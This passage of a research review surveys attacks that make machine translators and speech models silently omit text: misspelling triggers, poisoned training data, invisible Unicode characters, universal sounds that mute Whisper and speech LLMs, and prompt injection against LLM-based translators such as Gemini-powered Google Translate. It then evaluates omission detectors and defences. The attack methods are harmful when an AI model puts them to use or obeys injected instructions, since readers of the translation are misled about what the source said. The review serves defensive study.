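*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* describes a "controlled" attack, which removes a chosen word from the translation. The attacker makes small spelling changes to the source text until the model stops producing that word. The researchers suggest that the attack could protect privacy, by making sensitive details hard to translate, or corrupt a message, by removing a word like "not" or "kidding". They tested it on small models that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Successful attacks changed fewer than two characters on average when they used the model's gradients, and between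 five and eight when they made random changes.

In the published examples, though, the model usually replaces the word with something else. One German sentence is about a woman named Auguste, whom the model normally calls "Augustine". When the attacker changes the spelling to "Afuiguste", the model calls her "Rutgers". The English still mentions a woman but gives the wrong name, so this is a mistranslation. In another example, the attacker misspells a German swear word, and the end of the translation changes from "so damn, so damn, so damn" to "so much of all, so much of all that needs to be". This removes the swearing but makes the sentence rambling rather than shorter.

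The test for success doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The researchers compared each result with an ideal translation in which a marker for an unknown word replaces the chosen word and everything else stays the same. If T is the original translation, T′ the translation after the attack and T* the ideal, the attack succeeds when

BLEU(T, T′) / BLEU(T, T*) ≥ α,

where a higher α makes the test stricter. A wrong word in the gap scores the same as the marker, because neither matches the original. "Rutgers" therefore counts as a perfect result.

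Some attacks delete or change the source word itself, so its translation should disappear anyway. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* checked three ways of removing a word, including the one Wallace and colleagues used in 2020, and found that 61% to 68% of the resulting examples were invalid for this reason. Even replacing 30% of the source tokens at random counted as removing the chosen word in 54% of cases. When the researchers protected that word and accepted any of its dictionary translations as correct, random replacement succeeded in 11% of cases.

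Their own attack, under the same rules, changes about 12% of the tokens. It removed the word's translation in 82.8% of cases with an older recurrent model and 72.9% with a Transformer. On a much larger set of English web sentences, the Transformer's rate was 57.9%.

These figures are upper limits on omission, because an attack counts as successful whenever none of the dictionary's translations appears in the output. That includes cases where the output has a wrong word or a good synonym that the dictionary lacks. The source texts also weren't very natural. When people rated 100 of them, they called 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless.

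The five-edit test for NMT-Obfuscator is better suited to detecting omissions, because it counts an attack as failed when a long hidden passage is mistranslated rather than left out.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text on the web, hoping that developers will train a translator on it. The published attacks of this kind try to add or change words, but one of them depends on accidental omission.

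Developers often create extra training data by back-translation. To train a German-to-English model, for example, they take ordinary English text, have another model translate it into German, and train on the resulting pairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, planted English sentences that called Albert Einstein a "reprobate". If the back-translation drops the insult, neutral German is paired with insulting English, and a model trained on such pairs learns to add the insult when it translates harmless German. The researchers report that poisoned sentences making up 0.02% of the training set were enough.

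They also got commercial translators to drop the word. They gave two services an English sentence with "reprobate" between "winner of the Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein", to be translated into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left the word out, and the sixth, in French, rendered the phrase as "Nobel Prize of disapproval". Wang and colleagues suspect that the services translate the two familiar phrases confidently and ignore what comes between them. When they reused the same fragment in new sentences, the word usually disappeared again. They found the omission by trial and error, without gradients or a copy of the system. But it removes only one awkwardly placed word, which is much less than removing a sentence about a bomb.

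In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) planted complete sentence pairs instead. Their poisoned German-to-English model translated a phrase meaning "help refugees" as "stop refugees". With 32 bad pairs among 200,000, the attack worked at least 65% of the time. They also put bad pairs on copies of bilingual web pages, and a standard tool for collecting training data accepted 35% of the bad pairs and 42% of the clean ones.

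In principle, an attacker could teach a model to drop a phrase by planting pairs in which the translation lacks it. Neither paper tests this. The collection tool might reject such pairs more often than pairs with one wrong word, since their two sides would match less well. However, the truncated pairs in Europarl show that some incomplete translations get into training data.

### Invisible characters

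Anyone who reads the source text can see the triggers in the two main attacks. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed texts in ways that people can't see or are unlikely to notice. They inserted characters that take up no space, swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, and added control characters that make text display in a different order from how it is stored. In one example, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are reversed, so the French translation gives the account as 4321.

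That is a mistranslation, and the study wasn't looking for omissions. Its search tried to push the translation as far as possible from the original, which either dropping or garbling a clause would do. Boucher and colleagues scored the damage with BLEU and edit distance, neither of which distinguishes a missing word from a wrong one. They used 500 sentences for an open English-to-French model and 20 each for Google Translate and Microsoft's service.

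Their "deletion" method adds text to the translator's input rather than deleting any from the translation. The attacker inserts a letter followed by a backspace character, which hides the letter on screen, but the translator still receives it.

### Muting Whisper

Attacks on speech systems are more like the suffix dropper because they directly target the end-of-sequence token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's Whisper, a family of open models that can transcribe speech or translate it into English. Whisper has an encoder and a decoder like the translation models described earlier, and it stops when it writes an end-of-sequence token.

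The researchers looked for a short sound that would make Whisper write this token first when someone played the sound before any recording. If s is the sound and x₁ to xₙ are the training recordings, they chose the s that maximised

P(end | s + x₁) × P(end | s + x₂) × … × P(end | s + xₙ).

As with the suffix dropper, the attacker builds one trigger for many inputs. But the attacker doesn't need to preserve any part of the text, so only the first token matters.

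Sound is also much easier to optimise than text. The 0.64-second sound consists of 10,240 numbers, and the attacker can adjust each one slightly by following the gradient. The researchers limited the sound's loudness to keep it quieter than normal speech, and they expect it to resemble static.

They trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models on recordings of audiobooks, then tested the sounds on 2,939 new clips averaging about six seconds. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the clips produced no transcript. Without the attack, transcripts averaged nearly 18 words. The same sounds muted at least 92% of clips from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a collection of volunteers' recordings.

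Raina and colleagues also tried a random sound and found that it had no effect, which shows that Whisper doesn't simply stop whenever noise comes before speech. The two main text attacks lack this kind of comparison.

They then measured saliency, which here means how strongly a small change in one part of the audio would affect the model's first token. The smallest model was about 170 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech in clips that the attack muted, but only about half as sensitive in clips where the attack failed. The medium model showed the same pattern, with ratios of about 24 and 0.4.

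So when the attack works, the model stops largely because of the added sound. This fits the researchers' description of the sound as a spoken version of the end token. The finding doesn't show what happens to the speech inside the model, which might still represent the unwritten words well. The measurements also come from transcription, so they don't explain the results for translation.

### The same sound in translation

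Whisper's decoder receives a token that sets whether it transcribes or translates. The researchers built their sounds to attack English transcription, but they also played them before recordings in four other languages and asked for English translations. The table gives the percentage of clips that produced an empty translation.

| Whisper model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
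| Tiny | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Base | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

The attack carries over almost completely to the tiny model (39 million parameters) but much less well to the medium one (769 million). The researchers didn't test the large model. They suggest the attack weakens as the source language gets further from English, but the pattern is uneven. The small model's Korean translations were muted more often than its French ones, and the medium model was far more vulnerable in German than in French.

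These figures don't mean that larger models are safe when they translate, because each sound was trained on English transcription and the test changed both the language and the task. An attacker who trained the sound on German speech with Whisper set to translate might do better. When the task stayed the same, the medium model was nearly as easy to mute as the tiny one.

A sound built to mute one Whisper model usually doesn't work on another. The researchers could train one sound to work on several models, but they don't expect it to mute a model left out of the training.

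### Speech language models

A speech language model joins a speech encoder to a general language model, so users can tell it in words what to do with a recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests the muting attack on two open models of this kind. Qwen2-Audio combines the encoder of a large Whisper model with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and Granite-Speech is built on an 8-billion-parameter language model from IBM.

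The 0.64-second sound no longer muted any of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts, although it made them less accurate. Longer sounds worked much better. The table gives the percentage of audiobook clips with an empty transcript, for both greedy decoding and a beam search that kept five candidates.

| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
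| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

The decoding method matters a great deal for Granite-Speech. Ma and colleagues used beam search with a setting that favours longer outputs, so a full transcript could still outscore the empty one. This setting evidently offers some protection, but a longer sound overcame much of it, and the setting made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio.

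A listener is much more likely to notice 3.2 seconds of added noise than 0.64 seconds, especially before a short message. The attacker also needs full access to the model to build the sound. The researchers didn't test the attack on a closed model.

They did test whether the sound's effect depends on the user's request. They built a 3.2-second sound using a request for a transcript, then asked Qwen2-Audio for a French translation instead. On four collections of English speech, between 97.0% and 99.7% of the outputs were still empty. In a separate multilingual collection, the rate was 100% for English and 99.8% for Chinese, but 88.9% for Japanese and 58.7% for German. The attack worked better here than on Whisper's medium model, even though Qwen2-Audio is several times larger. They didn't repeat the translation test on Granite-Speech.

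### Muting one language and keeping another

In speech, the closest equivalent to hiding only part of a text is what Ma and colleagues call a selective attack. They trained a sound to stop Qwen2-Audio from transcribing speech in one language without changing its transcripts of speech in another.

| Aim of the sound | Clips muted in the unwanted language | Clips muted in the other language |
| --- | --- | --- |
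| Mute English, keep French | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| Mute French, keep English | 62.1% | 2.6% |
| Mute English, keep Chinese | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| Mute Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 0.0% |

The model kept writing in the language the attacker wanted to preserve, though not always as accurately. The word error rate for English rose from 5.6% to 19.0% with the sound that muted French, while the rate for French rose only from 10.3% to 12.6% with the sound that muted English.

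This shows that a fixed trigger's effect can depend on what follows it. But each clip was in one language, and the sound muted either the whole clip or none of it. The closest experiment to omitting part of a text would use a recording that switches from French to English halfway through, and the attack would succeed if the model transcribed the French and then stopped. All the selective tests also used transcription, so they don't show whether the attack would work in translation.

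### Empty and partial outputs

A person who plays a recording and gets a blank page knows that something has gone wrong and can try again, use another service or ask somebody who speaks the language. A partial translation gives no such warning, so it is much more useful to an attacker who wants to mislead a reader.

However, a blank transcript is a warning only if somebody looks at it. Software that searches transcripts for hate speech will find none in an empty one, and both papers on muting name this as a danger. If a service cuts a long recording into short clips, transcribes them separately and joins the results, the text of a muted clip will also be missing, with no visible gap. The attacker would need to put the sound at the start of that clip. Neither paper reports testing this.

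The Whisper experiments provide some evidence of partial outputs. When the sound failed to mute a clip completely, it usually still shortened the transcript. For every 100 words in the medium model's normal transcripts of these clips, the attack deleted about 44, changed three and added three. For the tiny model, it deleted about 85, changed two and added fewer than one. The remaining text was therefore mostly unchanged.

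These results come from very few clips, roughly 65 for the medium model and 12 for the tiny one, and the clips were unusually long. A count of deleted words also doesn't show where the gaps were, which matters because a reader might not notice that a transcript stops after the first sentence but would notice if every second word were missing.

There are hints of the same effect in the translation results. For French, the medium model's translations averaged 13.0 words, counting the 10.5% that were empty as zero, so the others must have averaged about 14.6 words. The same calculation gives 9.0 words for German, 18.5 for Russian and 9.7 for Korean. The recordings contain the same set of sentences in each language, and the English versions average about 22 words in Ma and colleagues' transcripts, so many of the translations that weren't empty were probably incomplete. Raina and colleagues don't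 give the lengths of Whisper's English translations without the sound, so some of the shortfall could be normal for the model.

Granite-Speech behaved differently. With the 3.2-second sound and beam search, 46% of its transcripts were empty, but the average over all clips was still 16.2 words, so the remaining transcripts must have averaged about 30 words, compared with a normal average of 17.8. Ma and colleagues found that the model sometimes invented text or repeated phrases when the sound failed to silence it. A reader would probably notice the repetition. The muting rate alone therefore can't predict how often an attack will produce a convincing partial text, which neither study measures directly.

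### When the translator is a general language model

Speech language models take their instructions in words, but sound can override them. Ma and colleagues used a 3.2-second sound to make Qwen2-Audio write English transcripts when the user had asked for French translations. Text translators built on language models have a related weakness, because they receive both the instruction to translate and the text to be translated as words. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in the source text, which is called prompt injection.

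Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested this with 817 factual questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's T5, all old models by now. Before each question, they added a line telling the model to answer it and not to translate it. They counted a translation as successful if it ended in a question mark. With the added line, the average success rate fell from 73% to 49% for English-to-German translation and from 90% to 63% for German-to-English.

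In some tests with GPT-3 and Llama 2, the biggest model did worse than a smaller one, perhaps because it was better at following the wrong instruction. Showing Llama 2 one example translation first removed this effect.

Later that year, the same researchers extended the test to the systems in the 2024 WMT competition (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*). They compared general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 with models adapted for translation and four anonymous online services, using another language model to judge whether each output was a translation or an answer. With the simplest instruction, the judge classed 46% of the general models' outputs as answers, compared with 26% for the adapted models and 14% for the online services. For plain questions, the figure was 6% or 7% for each group, so some of the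 judge's labels were probably wrong.

The difference was smaller with a more elaborate format, in which the source text imitates a finished translation and then sets a new task. The judge classed 39% of the general models' outputs and 32% of the online services' outputs as answers. But 92% of the services' outputs ended in a question mark, so the 32% figure is probably too high. Systems that translated the plain questions better also tended to resist the attacks better, although the relationship was weak.

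These tests were not designed to find omissions, and some of their measures would miss one. The correct output translates everything, including the planted instruction. For example, a system that translated the question but silently dropped the instruction would still produce a question mark at the end. When a model answers the question instead of translating it, the question is missing from the output, but the reader sees an answer in its place and may well wonder why.

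### Google Translate's move to Gemini

Prompt injection now affects at least one widely used service, Google Translate. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved the service to its Gemini language models in December 2025. Users then found that adding an English instruction to a question in Chinese sometimes made the service answer the question.

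The mixture of languages may have helped the attack. Miceli-Barone and Sun had found that online services translating from Czech or Japanese performed worse when the planted text was in English than when it was in the expected source language.

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an informal replication on February 7, 2026. Most of the original examples worked again, though one question got an answer only about half the time. Several readers couldn't reproduce the behaviour. One reader got answers in a desktop browser but an ordinary translation when the same browser identified itself as a phone. Android Authority (2026) reports that the problem affected the new "Advanced" mode and that switching to "Classic" avoided it, which likely explains the different results.

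This gives an attacker at least two different targets within Google Translate. A trigger that worked in one mode might fail in the other, and the attacker may not know which mode the victim will use. The reports date from the first weeks after the change became widely known, and Google may have altered the service since.

None of these studies or reports tested a trigger that makes a general language model translate the first part of a text and silently drop the rest. The success rates for Bing in 2020, for the Marian models in 2024, and for prompt injection therefore can't be applied to Google's newer mode. To hide a passage by instruction, an attacker would need the model to follow the instruction, leave it out of the translation, and translate everything else normally. In the Google examples, the model followed the instructions, but its answers were visible in the output.

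The muting of Qwen2-Audio is the closest evidence that such an attack might be possible. It shows that an added input can make a language model of moderate size produce its end token when it should be translating. But an attacker can freely adjust 51,200 numbers in a 3.2-second sound, while a text trigger has to consist of a few tokens from a fixed list. Muting is also easier because the model only has to stop at once, without translating an innocent part first.

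## Can software or a second check reveal the missing passage?

Software that has both the source text and the translation can look for source content that is missing from the translation. Researchers have built several kinds of check that do this and tested them on accidental omissions by ordinary systems and on artificial ones made by deleting words from a translation or its source. None of the papers discussed here tested a check on omissions caused by a trigger.

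A check that works well on accidental omissions may work less well against an attack, because the attacker may be able to run the same check and reword the text until the omission goes undetected. If a check catches 90% of omissions and the attacker tries ten independent versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

### Length

The simplest check compares the lengths of the two texts. In the example about the NSA's website and the password, which Sadrizadeh and colleagues built against the French Marian model, the news item has 28 English words and its translation has 36, a ratio of 1.29. The trigger and the hidden passage add 11 words to the English and none to the French, which lowers the ratio to 36/39, or 0.92. This is low for French but wouldn't look alarming on its own.

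The attacker can make the change in the ratio smaller. If the hidden passage were "it's all fake", with a one-word trigger, the ratio would be 36/32, or 1.13, and the French would still be longer than the English. If the attacker kept the password but made the news item ten times as long, the ratio would be 360/291, or 1.24.

The Bing example is easier to catch because the junk also lengthens the source. The sentence about Apple's shares has 16 English words and 17 German ones, a German-to-English ratio of 1.06. With the six pieces of junk and the five words about the revolution added to the source, the ratio falls to 17/27, or 0.63.

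Counting sentences would reveal the gap in the password text, which has two sentences in English and one in French. It would miss the omission in both published Bing texts, which have the same number of sentences in English and German because no full stop comes before the hidden passage. A count would also raise false alarms, since translators often join or split sentences.

### Matching words between the two texts

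A word-alignment program looks for the counterpart of each source word in the translation. In the version that Wastl and colleagues tested in 2026, a multilingual model turns every word in both texts into a list of numbers, and the program measures how similar each source word is to each translated word. A source word's omission score is 1 minus its highest similarity. If the closest French word to "password" has a similarity of only 0.4, "password" scores 0.6, which suggests that the translation left it out.

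Long documents make this harder because they contain more accidental matches, especially among repeated names, prepositions and punctuation marks. Wastl and colleagues therefore compare large blocks of the two texts first. They keep the pairs that match well, along with their neighbours, then halve the block size and repeat until they reach single words. This stops a word on the first page from matching one on the last.

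They tested the method on the marked omissions from the 2024 WMT competition. They measured how often a randomly chosen missing word scored higher than a randomly chosen word that wasn't missing, where guessing would give 0.5. For whole documents, restricting the search raised the result from 0.831 to 0.867 for English-German and from 0.733 to 0.788 for Japanese-Chinese.

Because omissions are rare, even detectors with these high scores can produce mostly false alarms. A detector that scores 0.87 might flag 80% of missing words and 20% of the others. In 10,000 words of which 20 are missing, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 1,996, so a reviewer would have to check 2,012 words to find the 16 missing ones.

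A hidden passage should be easier to find than a single missing word, because it leaves a run of unmatched words at the end of the text. A program could be set to raise an alarm only when it finds several unmatched words in a row. The published scores rate each word separately, so they don't show how well this rule would work. Wastl and colleagues also tested their program on related documents from Swiss government sources, some of which lacked whole paragraphs found in the other language version. The program's scores correlated only modestly with human ratings of where the meaning differed, at 0.33 for English-German, 0.19 for English-French and 0.35 for English-Italian.

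An attacker could weaken the check by reusing words from the innocent text in the hidden passage. If the innocent text says that the meeting on Monday is open to everyone, and the hidden passage says that the meeting is not on Monday, every hidden word except "not" has a match in the translation.

Using a general language model to match words doesn't seem to help with long texts. With one example in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini matched words reasonably well between single sentences in some language pairs. On full documents, its error rate was at least 0.935 for all six pairs, where 1 means everything is wrong.

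### Deleting phrases to see whether the translation still fits

*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* describes contrastive conditioning, which uses an ordinary translation model to check for omissions. The program deletes a phrase from the source and checks whether the existing translation becomes more probable. In the paper's example, the German translation omits "after landing". Deleting those words from the English makes the translation more probable, so the program reports them as missing.

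The program scores a translation by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It uses a grammar parser to find complete phrases that contain at least one content word, such as a noun, a main verb or a number, and tries deleting only those.

The researchers tested this on translations from the 2020 WMT competition, in which human evaluators had marked the omissions. The first column below gives the share of flagged sentences that had an omission, and the second gives the share of sentences with omissions that the method flagged. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model, the supervised detector, on artificial omissions.

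| Method and languages | Correct flags | Omissions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive conditioning, English-German | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Supervised detector, English-German | 40.3% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive conditioning, Chinese-English | 25.8% | 62.0% |
| Supervised detector, Chinese-English | 49.6% | 9.4% |

The first column is probably a little too low, because language experts who checked a sample of the flagged phrases found some real omissions that all three original evaluators had overlooked. Even so, the experts confirmed an omission in only 36.3% of the flagged phrases for English-German and 13.8% for Chinese-English.

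The supervised detector did very well on artificial omissions but missed more than 90% of the real ones, which is a good reason to be wary of any check that has passed only artificial tests.

The researchers left out inputs with more than one sentence, so their results don't cover cases like the password text, where the hidden passage is a separate sentence. The program could also delete whole sentences, and in principle this should work well, because the French was the model's own translation of the news item and should fit it very closely.

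The check relies on the short translation having a low probability given the full source, but the search for a trigger raises that probability. If a trigger makes the short translation at least as probable with the hidden passage as without it, the check won't detect the omission. This is a particular danger when the checker and the translator are the same model. The paper used mBART50 as its checker, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked mBART50, among other models. A checker from a different model family would be safer.

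### Automatic quality scores

Quality estimation software scores a translation against its source text, without a human reference translation. Some of these programs used to be very poor at detecting truncated text. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) describe improving Google's scoring model by adding artificial omissions to its training data. They deleted one sentence from passages that had several, and cut between 20% and 80% of the words from the end of single-sentence passages.

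One of their examples closely resembles the output of an omission attack. The Czech source says that Washington left the nuclear deal with Iran and imposed sanctions that have hit the country's economy hard. The shortened English version ends at "imposed sanctions" and still reads as a complete sentence.

They then gave each model pairs of translations, one intact and one shortened, and counted how often it rated the shortened one as worse. The 2023 model did so in 57.75% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the 2024 model in 98.75%. In a separate comparison, the main version of the 2024 model rated the shortened translation as worse in 68.75% of cases when its final training included neither artificial examples nor an extra set of human ratings, and in 96.25% when it included both.

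The models in these results also had a human reference translation, which makes a gap much easier to see. Juraska and colleagues report similar trends for the versions without one. But the test is still easier than detecting a real attack, because the model only has to rank two versions of the same translation, whereas a service has a single translation and must decide whether its score is suspiciously low.

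In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) kept the artificial omissions when they moved the scoring model to a newer language model, Gemma 3. They also built a second program that lists individual errors and can quote the part of the source that the translation left out, which would be more useful to a reader than a score. However, they built it for the 2025 WMT competition, whose error-finding task didn't count omissions, so the program's results there don't show how well it finds them.

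In the M2PO paper, Wang and colleagues tested several scores on HalOmi, the collection of translations in which people labeled omissions. The table shows how closely each score agreed with those labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second column excludes partial omissions.

| Score | All translations | Without partial omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KIWI-XXL (quality estimation) | 0.54 | 0.66 |
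| XCOMET (quality estimation) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| WSPAlign (word alignment) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Coverage score (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The coverage score is a language model's estimate of how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. It detected omissions best, but every method was worse at detecting partial omissions than complete ones, and omission attacks produce partial omissions.

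Software that scores translations can rate one higher even though it leaves out more. For example, a German notice asks people to recycle only containers that are completely empty. One translation lost both "only" and "completely". Another lost just "completely" but had the slightly odd phrase "contribute emptied containers to recycling". KIWI-XXL gave the translation missing both words 69 out of 100 and the other 45. MetricX-24 also rated the less complete one better. Both apparently penalized the awkward verb more than the missing "only".

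Wang and colleagues found that the probability a translation model gives to the whole output is a more reliable signal. On HalOmi, this probability rose steadily as translations became more complete. As with contrastive conditioning, though, it should come from a model other than the one under attack.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

A service can also show both texts to a language model and ask whether the translation has a serious error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) did this for English-German, with a prompt that listed omissions among the errors to look for. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tried models small enough to run on a laptop, which would suit people who can't send confidential texts to an outside service.

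The score is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect answers, and it accounts for the possibility that one answer is much more common than the other. In the test data, 30% of the WMT21 pairs, 5.5% of the WMT22 pairs and half of the SynCED-EnDe pairs contained errors. The errors in SynCED-EnDe were artificial, and people had checked them.

| Model | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED-EnDe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
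| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| XLM-R-large, an older and much smaller model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained for the task | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained for the task | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the artificial errors but did poorly on WMT21, whose errors are subtler. Training improved scores a great deal on WMT22, but even the best model then scored 0.51 on WMT21. All these scores combine omissions with wrong names, reversed meanings and other serious errors, so a model's score on omissions alone could be higher or lower. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

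A missing final sentence should be one of the easier errors for a capable language model to detect. The bigger worry is that the model might follow instructions in the attacker's text, as language models sometimes do when translating. In these tests the model outputs a single label, "ERR" or "NOT", so an attacker would only need to change one word. Neither paper tests this attack. A word-alignment program isn't vulnerable to it, because it doesn't follow instructions.

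### Back-translation and questions

People who can't read a translation often check it by translating it back, but this can easily give false reassurance in an omission attack. Translating Bing's German sentence about Apple back into English produces a sensible sentence that fully matches the German, because the revolution was already missing from it. The gap shows up only when somebody compares the new English text with the original.

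Comparing the back-translation with the original doesn't require much knowledge of English. Both texts are in the same language, so a reader could lay them side by side and notice that the original has an extra line at the end, or let a program mark the differences. The trigger can't interfere with the back-translation, since it isn't in the German text. But translating twice adds new errors and changes of wording, which cause false alarms.

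Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, turned the comparison into a set of questions. They had in mind an English speaker who needs to decide whether a French translation of medical advice is safe to share. The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a second program discards any that the source doesn't support.
2. A language model writes questions about those facts.
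3. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. The program compares the two sets of answers.

For the Bing text, one question might be "When does the revolution begin?" It can be answered from the source (6pm) but not from the back-translation. This result is much more informative than a low score because it shows the user which information is missing.

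Ki and colleagues first tested the method on COVID-19 texts with artificial errors, including omitted words and phrases. Answers agreed less when the errors were serious. They then used medical translations with real errors that professional translators had marked, and simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation. The decision was right in 75.75% of cases with the best version of AskQE, compared with 68.85% when they measured the general similarity of the source and the back-translation. Two quality estimation models scored lower, XCOMET at 63.77% and MetricX at 59.57%.

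The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Ki and colleagues also tried a simple rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, and it was right 74.19% of the time. The method generated an average of only 3.4 questions per text, so this rule probably accepted nearly every translation. If so, most of the translations were acceptable, and a program could be right about 74% of the time without finding any errors.

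Averaging the answer scores can also hide a gap. On the real translations, the average agreement was 0.736 when the translation had no significant error and 0.688 when it had a critical one. If a text produces four questions and one is about the hidden passage, three perfect answers and one missing answer average 0.75, which is higher than the average for translations with no significant error. A service would do better to show the user any question that the back-translation doesn't answer.

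An attacker could try to keep the hidden passage out of the questions, for instance by placing it after a long text full of facts. The model that lists the facts also reads the trigger, and perhaps an instruction to ignore what follows.

### A second translator

For a reader who knows only the target language and has no special software, the most practical check is to paste the source text into another translation service and compare the two results. The reader can understand both, so an extra sentence in one is easy to see.

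A second translator can reveal the missing passage only if the trigger fails on that system. Only 11.5% of Wallace and colleagues' nonsense attacks carried over between separately trained models. If omission triggers behaved the same way, a second translator would reveal nearly nine in ten of them. But that figure comes from a different attack on small models. Large services may be more alike because they can train on much of the same web text, and the 2020 trigger, found by searching on a copy, did work on Bing.

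A determined attacker could also search for a trigger that works on several systems, which helped Merkhofer and colleagues' paraphrases transfer to other systems. The reader can make this harder by choosing a second service the attacker is unlikely to expect.

### Splitting the text

Translating each sentence separately would defeat the trigger in the password text, because a full stop comes before "Although". At worst, the model might return nothing for the second sentence, which the service could easily detect.

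The Bing triggers follow a comma and could still work. Splitting at commas too would break up ordinary sentences and damage their translations.

Even splitting at full stops can remove context that the translator needs. In "The bridge is closed. It is unsafe", a German translator needs the first sentence to choose the right word for "it". A service could keep the context by translating the whole text as usual, then translating each sentence separately and using the second version only as a check. If the separate translations mention a password and the main one doesn't, that would suggest an omission. This would roughly double the computation, and the check could still miss a hidden passage joined to another sentence with a comma.

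### Filtering odd wording

A filter could block text from translation if a language model assigns it too low a probability. This should work against "kostenfrei übrigens categories" in an English sentence, especially if the filter scores each word separately instead of averaging over the text. It would also block many harmless posts with misspellings, unusual names or a mixture of languages.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured perplexity but didn't test a filter, and their averages suggest that a single cutoff would work badly. Texts from the adapted suffix dropper that hid the password from the German Marian model had an average perplexity of 102. Texts from NMT-Obfuscator that hid the secret code from the French one averaged 123. A cutoff of 110 would stop a typical text from NMT-Obfuscator, the more natural attack, and let through a typical text from the clumsier suffix dropper. A word-by-word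 filter would be unlikely to flag "Although" at the start of a sentence.

### Training models to leave less out

Developers can also try to fix the translator with adversarial training. They run the attack on their own model, pair each attacked text with a complete translation, and train the model on those pairs. The training data would then include many examples in which "although" or a string of junk comes before a passage that the model has to translate.

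Neither of the main papers on omission attacks tried this. A fair test would need a fresh search for triggers on the retrained model.

Other methods train models to avoid accidental omissions. One, word-alignment preference, teaches a model which translations to prefer based on the match between source words and translated words. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods often make translations more complete but somewhat lower their general quality.

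Their own method, M2PO, is meant to avoid that drawback. For each source text, they collected eight translations, half from GPT-4o-mini and half from the model they wanted to improve. A quality estimation model scored each translation out of 100. A language model then rated how faithful the translation was, and they multiplied the score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, with lower multipliers for less faithful translations. A fluent translation with a score of 90 would drop to 27 if it was rated mostly unfaithful.

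They combined this result with the model's own confidence in each translation to rank all eight. Then they trained the model to prefer the best to the worst, the second best to the second worst, and so on. The inner pairs matter because a translation missing one clause usually ranks in the middle, where a method that compares only the best and the worst would never use it.

After training, a 9-billion-parameter model's average coverage score on the 2023 WMT test set rose from 96.1 to 97.9 out of 100. The share of translations with partial errors, which include invented content as well as omissions, roughly halved to 3.0%. For 450 source texts chosen to include many difficult cases, human evaluators rated 72.7% of the original model's translations as fully faithful, compared with 89.1% after training.

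This is a large improvement for ordinary users. It might also help against attacks, because a trigger would need a stronger effect to cut off a model that rarely stops early. But the training used ordinary texts, and a model that is very reliable on those can still fail on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues didn't test any triggers.

### Making a service harder to copy

Wallace and colleagues proposed a defence in 2020 against an earlier stage of the attack, in which the attacker copies the translation service. The service returns alternative translations that would mislead a model trained on them. The operator doesn't know what the attacker's copy looks like, so it chooses these translations using ten versions of a model of its own, saved at different points in training.

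The table shows how three settings affected the transfer of the nonsense attacks. The first column gives how similar an alternative translation had to be to the normal one, and the last gives how closely the copy's translations matched the original's. Both are BLEU scores out of 100.

| Required similarity | Attacks that transferred | Match between copy and original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 38% | 69.7 |
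| 90 | 32.5% | 63.9 |
| 80 | 29.5% | 57.8 |
| 70 | 27% | 53.5 |

Some attacks would transfer without any copying, since 11.5% transfer between separately trained models. Taking that rate as the minimum, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the defence prevents 20% to 40% of the extra successes an attacker gains from having a copy. They didn't measure its effect on the suffix dropper. The defence doesn't protect open models such as Marian, because attackers can search them for triggers directly.

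## What does this mean for people who rely on translated text?

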